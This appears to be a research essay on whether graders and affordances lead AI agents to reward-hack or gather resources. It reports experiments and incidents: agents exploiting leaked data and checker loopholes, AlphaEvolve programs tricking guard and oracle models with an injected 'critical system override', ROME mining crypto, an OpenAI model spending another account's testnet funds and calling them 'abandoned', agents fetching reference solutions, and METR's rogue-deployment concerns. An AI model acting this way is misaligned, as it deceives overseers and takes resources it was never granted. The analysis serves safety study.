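Across seven agents and 1,258 runs, two judge models classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking on average. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in many runs, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was 82.5% on the task with shared sources and 16.3% on a task where the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn. A stricter prompt, which told agents to discard any gain from leakage or overlapping sources, lowered the overall rate from 60.2% to 54.0%.

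The 60.2% figure is hard to interpret as dishonesty. Under the standard prompt, agents were supposed to get the lowest error, and averaging the training answers by source broke none of the stated rules. The sample log in the instructions included "try target mean by group" as an experiment. The judges' instructions also counted a run as reward hacking if ordinary optimisation produced a solution that did much worse on the hidden set. The figure therefore measures how often agents took the best available score without making sure it would hold up on new data, which is a fault in a researcher but a milder one than cheating.

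The 54.0% figure is more worrying because the stricter prompt named the problem. Across both prompts, 681 runs were flagged by both judges. In 59% of those runs, the agent's own notes identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid.

None of the planted shortcuts involved acquiring resources, because everything the agent needed was in the files it had been given. Making the evaluator read-only couldn't prevent these shortcuts. The agents had tools and a score that rewarded every improvement, but the easiest gain was in the assigned material, and most of them found it there.

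### Autoresearch

Before building these tasks, Prasad and colleagues tried two existing set-ups. One was autoresearch, an open-source project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. In it, an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model that starts from random values. The agent's instructions are much more rigid than those in *PostTrainBench*. It starts with working training scripts, tries each idea on a separate branch of the code, drops the branch if the result is no better, and logs every experiment, including failures.

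Prasad and colleagues ran agents in autoresearch and found no clear cheating. They still found none after telling agents that the results were for a funding demo and had to be strong, cutting the computing budget for each experiment, and setting targets that no agent could meet.

This differs from the office tasks, where blocking the official route made shortcuts far more common. Prasad and colleagues attribute the difference to the clear instructions and the enforced routine. They also note that in such an open-ended task, an agent can keep making small, legitimate changes indefinitely. That may be why the impossible targets had so little effect, since an agent in autoresearch could always try another learning rate, while an agent on a blocked route in the office tasks had nothing useful left to do. If so, a grader that always rewards a little more could cause less rule-breaking than a pass-or-fail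 test that the agent can't pass. This is only a suggestion, because the runs were few and preliminary.

The other set-up was *PostTrainBench* itself, with and without the four rules that forbid specific cheats. Claude didn't cheat in any of the four runs with the rules, but it cheated four times in the five runs without them. Removing the rules changed what the instructions allowed but not the agent's tools so, as far as one can tell from nine runs, the extra cheating came from the wording alone.

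Agents have a strong incentive to use test data because it can raise scores so much. With the rules in place, ten hours of work brought the smallest model to 53.0% on HumanEval. Without them, two of the cheating runs reached 86.0% and 99.4% with a two-hour budget. No plausible number of extra processors would have helped as much. An agent that can download the answers has little reason to look for a second H100, which may partly explain why agents in *PostTrainBench* did not gather compute.

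Adding one line that asked the agent to log its experiments, as autoresearch does, seemed at first to reduce cheating, which fell from two runs in three to none in three. The later experiment did not support this remedy. All its agents were told to keep a log, and also asking some of them to judge the validity of each experiment made almost no difference (56.3% against 55.6%, among runs with at least one logged experiment).

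### Continuous scores and pass-or-fail tests

None of these studies compares a grader that keeps rewarding improvement with one that stops. In June 2025, the research organisation METR published a closer comparison, based on two of its own task collections. RE-Bench consists of open-ended research engineering tasks with continuous scores, while most tasks in HCAST, a collection of software tasks, are pass or fail. METR found that cheating was far more common on RE-Bench. A later replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, reports that OpenAI's o3 in particular often exploited the evaluation environment instead of doing the intended work. It covers mainly the task most open to this, making a model's fine-tuning script run faster without changing the result.

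This fits the idea that a score without a ceiling produces more pressure, but agents could also see more of the scoring code in RE-Bench than in the other collection. An agent that can read how a script measures its running time can look for ways to fool the measurement. Visibility alone could make a large difference, since hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero in *ImpossibleBench*. To separate the two explanations, METR would have to test both kinds of grader with the scoring code visible and with it hidden. Even then, the result would be about cheating on the score, which need not involve gathering resources.

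METR has since examined resources more directly in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. Its staff gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about their use there. They concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. Such a group would need processor time that nobody had assigned to it, so starting one would be resource acquisition in the full sense. METR was judging what agents could do and might want to do, not counting cases in which they did it, and it did not conclude that a grader supplied the motive.

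### Programs that an evaluator runs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, also works toward a score that can keep rising, but it has far fewer ways to act. A language model writes a program, and a fixed piece of code called an evaluator runs it and scores the result. The better programs go back into the prompt, and the model writes variations on them. This can repeat any number of times, but AlphaEvolve can't change the evaluator. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives the example of packing circles, where the program proposes positions for the centres and the evaluator calculates the largest radius that fits, which is the score.

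Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them and matched it in 36. In most cases, the programs it generated searched for a solution instead of writing one down directly. Each search had a fixed time limit, for example 100 seconds, and started from the best solution that earlier programs had found.

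When Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of processor threads from 2 to 20 on one problem, the runs with more threads beat the published record much sooner. But the researchers set that number, and submitted programs could not change it. The output-only agent in the causal diagrams was in the same position.

The pressure led to better search methods instead. One problem asks how many points of a three-dimensional grid can be chosen so that no five lie on a sphere or a plane. Earlier researchers had used graphics processors, and their best answer for a grid with eight points to a side was 22. AlphaEvolve found 23 using slower, ordinary processors. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the thousands of unusual search methods it tried before one happened to work well.

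Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the project, writes in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was also extremely good at finding loopholes in the team's checking code. One problem asks for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first version of the checker accepted distances that were only approximately equal, so a polygon could pass if its corners were bunched so closely that all the distances were near zero. In other problems, the evaluator tested a condition at a finite number of points when it was supposed to hold everywhere, and programs exploited the gaps. As with judges that accept an empty answer, the score rose without the agent gaining any resources.

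Executed code is an intermediate case between writing and acting, because a submitted program is only text until someone runs it, and then it can do whatever the machine allows. AlphaEvolve's evaluators stop each program after a fixed time and use only the object it found. If an evaluator had a network connection and a stored password for a cloud account, a model that could only write would in effect have access to both.

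Planning is harder for an agent that acts through submitted code than for one with a shell, which can use the result of each command to choose the next. AlphaEvolve's language model has to put a whole plan into one program and receives the results only when it writes a later version. This probably makes gathering resources in many steps less likely, but it doesn't hinder gathering them with a single command.

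### When the program can call a language model

In two extra experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve's programs send questions to other language models. One was a logic puzzle with a $110 prize behind one of three doors and three guards, one who always lies, one who always tells the truth and one whose honesty depends on the question. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should win every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards couldn't follow the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The programs then began to manipulate the guards, first by asking them to answer as the truthful one and eventually by announcing "a critical system override" that suspended their roles, which earned the full $110.

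This puzzle has a maximum score, but the guards' mistakes had made it impossible to achieve with honest questions. AlphaEvolve generated code with comments describing the cheap guard model as the main problem. The better programs go back into the prompt, so comments like these can reach later attempts, which makes the code a simple form of persistent state.

The other experiment was a game in which programs guessed hidden mathematical functions. Each correct guess earned 1,000 units of play money. A program could pay 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask an oracle a simple question. The oracle was a cheap language model that knew the function and was instructed never to reveal it completely. At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Then they found wordings that made the oracle repeat the formula, and the best programs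 became those that could trick it fastest.

Here the agent did gain the hidden function, which the rules withheld. Georgiev and colleagues also ran an almost identical version of the game in which programs could check values but couldn't call any language model. The reward was the same, but there was no oracle to trick. This comparison comes about as close as any of these experiments to adding one affordance while leaving the grader unchanged, although the game was artificial and Georgiev and colleagues don't report how often the trick appeared. They fixed the leak by limiting the oracle to "yes" and "no", so it could no longer output the formula. The programs still earned 1,000 units for every correct guess.

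## Incidents in which agents gathered resources during training and testing

In these unplanned incidents, an agent takes resources during ordinary training or testing, someone notices, and the developer publishes an account. They happen on working systems with no planted shortcut, so they are less artificial than the office tasks. But nobody runs the same agent again with one feature changed, so it is hard to say what caused the behaviour. Five questions make the cases comparable: what the grader rewarded, which affordance the agent had, what it gained, whether the gain could raise its score, and what remains unknown. The table gives brief answers to the first four.

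| Case | What the grader rewarded | Affordance | What the agent gained | Could the gain raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's AI Scientist, 2024 | A finished research paper, scored by a language model | Experiment code it could edit | Running time, and nearly a terabyte of storage | Time could, storage couldn't |
| ROME, 2025 | Passing every unit test | Code execution and a way to reach the network | Processor time for mining, and an outside connection | Apparently not |
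| OpenAI's test-cryptocurrency case, 2026 | Not clear, though the assignment asked for working contracts | Code execution, internet access and publicly known keys | Fees paid from someone else's account | Yes, if the grader checked the contracts |
| OpenAI's summer evaluations, 2026 | Completing a set cybersecurity task | A shared package store the agents could write to | Other agents' findings | Yes, if they helped an agent pass |
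| Agent Lightning, 2026 | The outcome of a coding task | Repository history and network routes | Reference solutions | Yes, directly |

### Resources that could help with the task

The oldest case dates from August 2024, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI published *The AI Scientist*. The system used off-the-shelf language models to propose an idea in machine learning, edit a template of experiment code, run the experiments and write a paper. A language model then scored the paper as a conference reviewer would. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the agent edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

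Extra time could raise the score, since a paper with a finished experiment has more to report and the reviewer saw only the paper. Getting that time took only a small change to code that the agent had to edit anyway. But nobody had trained the models on the reviewer's scores, so they can't have learned the behavior from those scores. The agent may have read the timeout as a bug and fixed it as a hurried programmer might. Sakana reported that this happened in some cases but gave no count, so the rate is unknown.

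*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the resource was much more closely linked to the score. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a coding agent and rewarded it only for the outcome. Some agents fetched the reference solution, the known correct answer to the problem, and stopped only after the researchers closed off the repository history and the network routes.

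An agent can earn full marks by fetching a reference solution, which nobody assigned it for the task, and submitting it. If reward depends only on the outcome, training can reinforce the fetching along with everything else in the successful run. Agent Lightning often splits a run into several training samples, 2.4 on average, and gives each sample the reward of the whole run. Suppose an agent fetches the solution in one run and passes, earning a reward of 1, then works honestly on the same problem in another run and fails, earning 0. The average reward is ½, so every sample from the first run, including the one that contains the fetching, is ½ above average, and every sample from the honest run is ½ below.

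Closing the routes changed what the agents could do but not the reward, so this is fairly good evidence that access to the solutions mattered. It is weaker evidence about the agents' propensities, because an agent that can't reach a solution can't fetch it, whatever it learned in training. It remains unclear whether a model that had learned to fetch solutions would look for them again elsewhere.

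### Someone else's test money

OpenAI's case is harder to interpret, partly because the agent wrote down a justification. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that the task included replacing placeholder addresses with working contracts on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. Contracts are small programs that run on the network. Installing one costs a fee in Sepolia's own currency, which has no market value, and nobody had given the model an account that held any.

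The model first tried and failed to get the currency from websites that give it away. It then checked 362 accounts whose keys were effectively public, found one with enough money, and used it to pay. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that OpenAI described this on its Alignment Research Blog and included some of the model's reasoning. In that reasoning, the model considered whether using the funds was ethical and concluded that they were "effectively abandoned". Its final answer did not mention whose money it had spent.

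In the terms used for the bicycle report, the public key gave the model permission to spend, but its instructions did not. It is uncertain how clearly they ruled it out. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model could devise its own way to complete the task but was not allowed to spend from accounts it found. CoinGape's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Reveals Its AI Agent Stole Funds* reports only that the spending was unauthorised. The difference matters because agents in the office tasks took the shortcut more often when the policy was vague.

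The coverage doesn't explain how OpenAI scored the run. If the grader checked for working contracts, the model couldn't get full marks without paying the fee. But CoinGape mentions 12 passing unit tests and a successful build among the saved results. A grader that checked only those might have given the same marks to a version with placeholder addresses. Protos and Tom's Hardware quote reasoning about getting the contracts installed, with no mention of a score. The assignment alone might therefore explain the spending, even though The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* places it during training.

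The model took only what it needed for the assignment. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the model paid the network fees from the account and moved none of the account's money to another wallet. This fits the formal argument about fixed targets, because more currency would not have helped with the assignment once the contracts were running. OpenAI redacted the amount and the account's address, and the owner is still unidentified.

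Nobody had paid for the contracts, and the free sources had failed, so the model had much the same choice as the agents in the office tasks whose route was blocked. It based its reasoning on the likely harm, which it judged to be nil. OpenAI objects that the account holder's permission was a separate question. One run with worthless currency can't show whether a model that reasons this way would leave an account with real money alone or find another reason why the spending was acceptable.

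### A package store as common memory

In OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations of summer 2026, agents that were meant to be isolated came to share a memory through a package store, a server for software packages that they could write to. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 such agents. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that examined the same evaluations, found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

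The store held software that the agents needed, and few people would have listed it as persistent state. An inventory that records each service by its intended purpose can therefore miss an affordance. The agents had tools, a shared store and impossible tasks all at once, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

### ROME

Sakana's system also used resources in ways that could not improve its papers. In one run, it saved a copy of the model it was training after every update, filling nearly a terabyte of storage. In another, its code kept launching new copies of itself until someone intervened. Both look like programming mistakes, so heavy use of a resource is weak evidence that an agent was trying to acquire it. This caveat also applies to the best-known case of an agent taking processors.

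That case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team associated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The report introduces ROME, an open model for programming and other command-line work. The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which processors run calculations to earn coins.

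The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. But the alerts recurred irregularly over several runs, and they coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs recorded the agent issuing the commands that led to the traffic. It had used processors for mining and had opened a connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address, which allowed remote access to the machine.

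ROME's reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail grader that gave the agent a positive reward only when its work passed all the unit tests. The team kept the tests out of the agent's reach until the work was finished. The team had selected about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from some 60,000 candidates, so the agent could pass at least some of them honestly.

It is hard to see how mining could have helped, since coins don't make a program pass its tests and mining uses processors that could be doing something else. The team writes that the prompts didn't request the mining or the connection, and that the tasks didn't require them. It still calls them "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use. These two terms conflict in the causal diagrams, because a side effect has no path to the score. "Instrumental" is the team's interpretation, and the facts it reports fit "side effects"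 better.

IBTimes Singapore's *Alibaba Built an AI to Write Code* says that ROME apparently reasoned that more computing power and money would help it do its job. The team's account of the incident quotes no such reasoning. If ROME did have such a plan, it would have needed either a way to use the coins to pass tests before the episode ended or a goal that extended beyond the episode.

The mining software might instead have arrived with a task. The team drew its tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories and from developer forums, and coding agents routinely install other people's packages. If a package contained a hidden miner, the logs would show the agent running the command that started it, even if nothing in the agent's reasoning concerned mining. The security company Trend Micro has described criminals installing miners on this particular cloud. The team later put malicious files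 and vulnerable dependencies into its own safety training tasks, which suggests it took the danger seriously. However, the team says the agent set up the outside connection itself, which a planted miner would explain less well.

Imitation is another possible explanation. The text and code that language models learn from include instructions for mining and for remote connections, and system administration tasks call for similar commands. An agent that runs a very large number of commands will occasionally run a useless or harmful one. Training could then have strengthened it by accident, because of the way ROME's algorithm distributes credit. The algorithm divides a run into chunks, most of which end in a tool call, and gives chunk k the credit

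Gₖ = γ^Δ × R

where R is the reward for the whole run, Δ is the number of chunks between chunk k and the end, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. Whether the chunk contributed to the result makes no difference. If γ were 0.95, a mining command ten chunks before the end of a successful run would receive about 60% of the full credit. Over many runs this should cancel out, because successful runs without mining earn credit too. Over a few runs, a useless command can become more common by luck.

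The timing of the alerts doesn't show whether training strengthened a habit of mining. If it had done so steadily, the alerts should have become more frequent, and the team saw no clear pattern. But if particular tasks triggered the mining, the alerts would appear whenever those tasks came up and would also look irregular.

The team doesn't say where the coins were going, which is the most useful detail that could decide it. An account belonging to a known criminal group would point to planted software, while one that the agent had created would be much closer to evidence of a plan. The team also doesn't give the number of episodes, any durations or the version of the model, or say whether the episodes with mining passed their tests more often than others. Its software was designed to restrict each sandbox's network access, but the team doesn't explain whether those restrictions were active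 or how they failed.

It is a little unclear whether the agent acquired anything. If the processors were part of the workspace it had been given, the agent misused a resource it already had. But the team says the mining diverted compute from training, which suggests that the agent took capacity meant for something else. ROME is good evidence that an agent in training can set off mining on real processors, but so many details are missing that it provides little evidence that the agent sought those processors to improve its score.

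### Gathering under pass-or-fail graders

Most of these cases did not involve a grader that always rewards more. ROME's reward could rise no further once it passed every test, and Agent Lightning's depended on the outcome of each coding task. The agents in the summer evaluations had a set task to complete. OpenAI has described a similar case from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents had to retrieve a flag, a piece of text that proves success, from a simulated network. While trying to do so, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, one of which involved a credential that nobody had given it. The institute thinks the lack of explicit instructions on how the agents could use the open internet may have contributed.

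Agents can therefore gather resources even when their grader saturates, so putting a ceiling on the score may not prevent gathering. As the unreachable-target argument implies, a ceiling has no effect on an agent that is still below it. Agent Lightning's model was below the ceiling much of the time. Even after training, it solved only 56.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, up from 41.8%.

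Of these cases, Agent Lightning supports this result best, because the solutions plainly raised the score. ROME hardly supports it. If mining couldn't help the agent pass, removing the ceiling on its reward would presumably not have changed its behaviour. In the test-cryptocurrency case, the assignment had a fixed end point, but it is uncertain whether the grader did.

*The AI Scientist* comes closest to having a grader that always rewards more, since a reviewer can nearly always prefer a slightly better paper. But its agent extended the time limit when an experiment had failed to finish, so it was making up for a failure rather than improving an acceptable result. None of the five cases clearly shows an agent gathering resources to improve work that was already acceptable. Such a case would be the most direct evidence an incident could provide for the claim, because only a grader that keeps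 rewarding higher quality would reward that behavior.

The lack of such a case doesn't show that graders without a ceiling are safer. Developers commonly train coding agents on pass-or-fail tests, because a computer can run them. Suppose a developer does 900,000 runs with pass-or-fail graders and 100,000 with graders without a ceiling, and agents gather resources in 1 of every 100,000 runs in the first group and 5 of every 100,000 in the second. The developer should expect nine incidents in the first group and five in the second. Anyone who only counted incidents would conclude that pass-or-fail graders were riskier, although the risk per run was five times as high with graders without a ceiling.

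### Cases that never become public

The rates in that example are invented because there are no real ones in the published accounts. Calculating a rate would require the number of runs in which agents gathered resources and the number in which they could have, and the accounts include neither. *Let It Flow* mentions training on more than a million recorded runs, but that total covers several stages of training, and the team doesn't say how many runs involved mining. Its description would fit a rate of ten in a million or ten thousand in a million.

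The number of published cases is too low because a case becomes public only if the behaviour leaves a trace, someone notices it, and the developer investigates and decides to publish. If monitoring catches a tenth of cases and a developer publishes 30% of those, there are about 33 actual cases for every published one. Thirty-three cases in ten thousand runs is a rate of 0.33%, which would worry anyone who deploys agents at scale, but in ten million runs the rate would be a thousand times lower.

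These stages can easily fail in practice. OpenAI found the spending of test currency on 25 September, three months after it happened, and only because it had expanded its monitoring that month. In the summer evaluations, its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the tests, according to Fortune (2026). ROME's team learned of the mining from a firewall, after the training curves had shown no sign of it. An agent that used idle processors inside the same network, without sending traffic out, might not have set off any alert.

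Which incidents become public also depends partly on what developers disclose. In September 2026, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a long-dormant German wiki for programmers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Later that month it published six other cases of misaligned behaviour, one of which involved a found API key. The Paypers notes that OpenAI did not intend these disclosures to show how often such behaviour occurs.

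The filters also distort the mix of cases. Mining and cryptocurrency attract attention from security software and newspapers, while a longer time limit in a script does not. Sakana's example of the latter is known mainly because the company described it in its own paper. Developers that monitor carefully and publish openly will seem to have more misbehaving agents than those that do neither. Published incidents therefore can't show whether agents gather money more often than time, or whether one company's models are worse than another's.

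Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts from the summer evaluations, including the agents' raw reasoning, so it could describe what those agents did far better than a press report could. But the transcripts focused on a single week, 7 to 13 July, which the investigators examined because an attack had taken place. The sample therefore can't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary weeks.

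For the same reason, the fact that every agent in the table had some affordance is little evidence of how much affordances matter. An agent without any means of gathering resources can't produce an incident, so they would all have one even if shells, accounts or writable stores did nothing to encourage gathering. Measuring how much an affordance adds would require knowing how often agents have it and gather nothing. Selection is less of a problem for the point about graders, since a single well-documented case of gathering under a pass-or-fail test shows that such cases exist, however it was found.

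OpenAI says its misalignment monitoring now covers all traffic. If so, the company could publish how many runs it monitored and how many it flagged, broken down by type of grader and by what the agents could access.

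## Surveys of the tools and permissions that deployed agents are given

Published incidents don't show how many other agents have the same tools and permissions, but three studies from early 2026 give partial evidence. One counts the tools that developers publish, another records what companies say about their agents, and the third samples what agents did for paying customers.

### Tools that read and tools that act

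Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Developers write small programs, called servers, that offer agents tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending an email. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers, covering the protocol's release to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by what they do, and human reviewers agreed with it 81% of the time.

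| What the tool does | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads information | Search for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses or plans | Run a calculation | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Changes something outside the agent | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Over those sixteen months, tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most of the growth came from general tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. An agent with a browser can open accounts, download datasets and fill in order forms, so the limits of what it can do are harder to determine than for an agent whose tool only moves one cryptocurrency.

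The download figures are a rough measure of use. Only 3,854 of the servers had any download data, and a download records an installation, not a use. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If someone installs a browser server with four tools that read and sixteen that act, and only reads web pages with it, the installation still counts as 80% action. On npm, one of the two download sites in the study, 13 servers account for 79% of all downloads, so the success of a few packages could explain much of the trend.

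The split between reading and acting also doesn't show very well which tools help an agent acquire resources. An agent can use a read-only tool to take data it wasn't assigned, as o3 did when it copied answers from an index meant for the grader. Memory tools create persistent state, but they fall under analysis and planning in this scheme. Many tools that act, such as those that edit documents, give the agent no new resources.

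Stein found 47 servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, about 8% of all servers in the dataset. It isn't clear how many of these can spend money. The text describes them as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with any payment tools, which could include ones that only display past invoices. The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold over this period and the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold, so payment servers seem to have grown at about the same rate as tools overall. Some of these servers give an agent a great deal of freedom. One, for a cryptocurrency network called Base, holds the key that signs transactions, so the agent can send money without anyone else's approval.

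### Human approval

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, describe 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They worked from public documentation and letters to developers and didn't test the agents. All 30 can change things on a computer and choose their own tools, but that was a condition for inclusion, so the index can't show how common such abilities are among AI products generally. It is more useful on the rules around them:

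- Three command-line agents ask the user before editing files or running commands.
- Four browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying.
- Six business platforms let an agent start when something happens, such as a new email, and finish with no person involved.
- Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that run autonomously have none.
- Nine have a documented sandbox, which confines the agent to part of a machine or network.

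Some agents may have stop controls or sandboxes that their documentation doesn't mention, so the true numbers could be higher. Requiring approval only for payments would leave most resources uncovered. For example, a browser agent that has to ask before buying a dataset may not have to ask before copying one from a site where the user is already logged in.

Agents in actual use seem to be more closely supervised. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents through the company's public interface. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements from the context of single calls, and it could not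 see safeguards that customers had built elsewhere.

Humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest. This is a problem for catching resource gathering, which the formal argument expects on long jobs, where the agent has time to benefit from it. People also approve fewer individual actions as they get used to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks before each action. New users turn this off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they are still monitoring it, but they can only interrupt actions they notice.

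The 0.8% figure is a rate per call, and agents make many calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would contain at least one about 55% of the time, although they are probably concentrated in a few kinds of work. The figure may also exclude some resource gathering, which is often reversible. In the office tasks, finance could have returned the cloud credits that agents moved between teams, so those transfers might not have counted as irreversible.

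### Processes, memory and credentials

An agent with a shell can start other programs, and these products normally rely on this. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) says that a running agent is often a tree of processes: the main program, the MCP servers it launches, and the shells and browsers that those servers control. An MCP server on the user's machine runs with the user's account permissions. Unless a sandbox or an approval rule prevents it, the agent can do much of what the user can do there, even when the task does not require it. Claude Code can also give parts of a job to subagents that work at the same time. This lets one request use more computing, though it is not acquisition if the user has allowed it.

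Saved memory can be as simple as a hierarchy of text files, which is how Staufer and colleagues list Claude Code's. An agent that can edit files can leave itself notes with the same tool it uses for its work. Settings are often stored in files too, and one of Claude Code's settings files determines which tools it may run without asking the user. As with the time limit in Sakana's experiment code, it matters whether the agent can edit that file. By default, Claude Code can write only inside the folder where it started, and it asks before writing, but it no longer asks if the user has turned off approval.

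Credentials can also outlast the job that needed them. Stripe Projects, a service from the payments company Stripe, lets a person or an agent add hosting, databases, sandboxes, web data or access to other AI models with a command. The service creates the account and writes the new credentials into the project's files, so nobody has to copy keys between websites. But a later run may find working keys in the folder without knowing what their owner meant them for. An agent in *PostTrainBench* misused a key that the researchers had supplied only for scoring.

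### Paying for compute and data

Cloudflare (2026), which sells web hosting and related services, announced in April that agents could become customers through the same system. The agent picks a service from a catalogue, and Stripe vouches for the user's identity. Cloudflare then opens an account if the user has none and sends back a token that lets the agent use the account. Stripe also supplies a payment token, so the agent can subscribe or buy a web address without seeing the user's card number. A person has to accept the terms of service, and the agent asks for a payment method if there isn't one on file.

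The default limit is $100 a month with each provider, so an agent that used ten of them could spend $1,000 a month before anyone raised it. The catalogue may matter more than the spending limit. Cloudflare points out that the user doesn't need to know what services exist, because the agent can find them. This greatly extends what Sharkey and colleagues call an agent's reachable capabilities, from one command-line tool to servers, databases and other models.

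Reports in early 2026 also described agents buying "compute credits" from their own wallets. These reports trace back to Alchemy, a company that sells access to blockchain data. The purchases are real, but the phrase is misleading because the credits pay for requests to Alchemy's data services, not for processor time that an agent could use to run its own code. When an agent requests data, Alchemy replies with a price. The agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, which also serves as its identity, and then gets the data. It can start with $1 and top up automatically when the balance runs out, with no contract or approval, but someone has to put money in the wallet first.

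Agents, or the people running them, don't yet seem to use such payments much. Alchemy's service relies on x402, an open payment standard from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from a16z crypto, which invests in the field, compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million visible on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that were trading with themselves. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* puts the monthly total at $1.19 million in May 2026, down 77% from its peak the previous November, and reports that wallets' approval steps still hinder unattended payments. According to TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain transactions, much of the volume in late 2025 was speculation, and in the first half of 2026 most of it went through a single payment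 contract. These totals cover only x402 and leave out ordinary card payments, including those through Stripe, but agents still seem to buy far less than they could.

### Where pressure comes from after training

Tools and accounts let a deployed agent gather resources, but they don't give it a reason to. In training, the grader supplies that reason. After release, developers usually aren't training the model on the job it is doing, and often nobody scores the job at all. A user who looks at the result and either accepts it or asks for changes works as a saturating grader, one that stops rewarding more once there is enough. When people interrupted Claude Code, they did so 7% of the time because they already had enough help to carry on alone, and 17% of the time because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

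The jobs are also mostly short. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and only around one in a thousand lasts more than 40 minutes. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of organisations using agents limited their autonomy, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. Such limits mainly hinder resource gathering that takes many steps.

Any pressure on a deployed agent to keep improving has to come from somewhere else, possibly its instructions. The more autonomous uses that Anthropic found included trading cryptocurrency for profit and entering models in data science competitions. Profit has no maximum, and a leaderboard usually rewards even a small gain. More money would help with the trading, and more processors or data might help in a competition. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it doesn't say what share of agents have goals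 like these.

A loop could also keep sending the work back to the agent, as in the feedback experiments of Pan and colleagues. If a program sends the bicycle-report agent ten requests of 5 steps each, the agent earns 138 units in total if it gets the extra processors during the first request and they stay available, compared with 50 if it never gets them. The larger total gives the agent a reason to gather resources only if its objective includes the later requests, as in the two-episode example. Saved notes that set out a long-term goal could supply such an objective, so memory and automatic triggers could matter more together than either does alone.

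The model may also have habits from training. A tendency to exploit weaknesses, like the one Thaman measured in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, might persist even when there is no score to raise. Habits can also lead agents to use less than they are given, as in *PostTrainBench*, where some agents stopped after two or three of their ten hours. It is impossible to tell from a list of tools which of these sources of pressure is present, or whether any is, because the same browser tool can be used to check a price or to run a trading program all night.

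### From having a tool to using it

Even full records of an agent's tools and instructions would not show how its model tends to behave. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 would look the same in a survey of permissions in the office tasks, but only Gemini used the transfer tool to take another team's credits.

In Anthropic's data, 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to ask for missing credentials or access. This is the closest these studies come to measuring what agents tend to do. Asking is what a user would want from an agent that can't continue, and the figure suggests that agents run into missing access fairly often. But the sample includes only turns in which Claude stopped. If an agent found a key and carried on, as OpenAI's model did with the test currency, that step would not be counted among the requests for access.

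A more useful figure would show how often the agent asked for access, gave up or got access on its own, out of all sessions in which it lacked access it needed. Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions, so it could probably estimate this. The hard part would be judging from a transcript alone which access the user had meant to allow.
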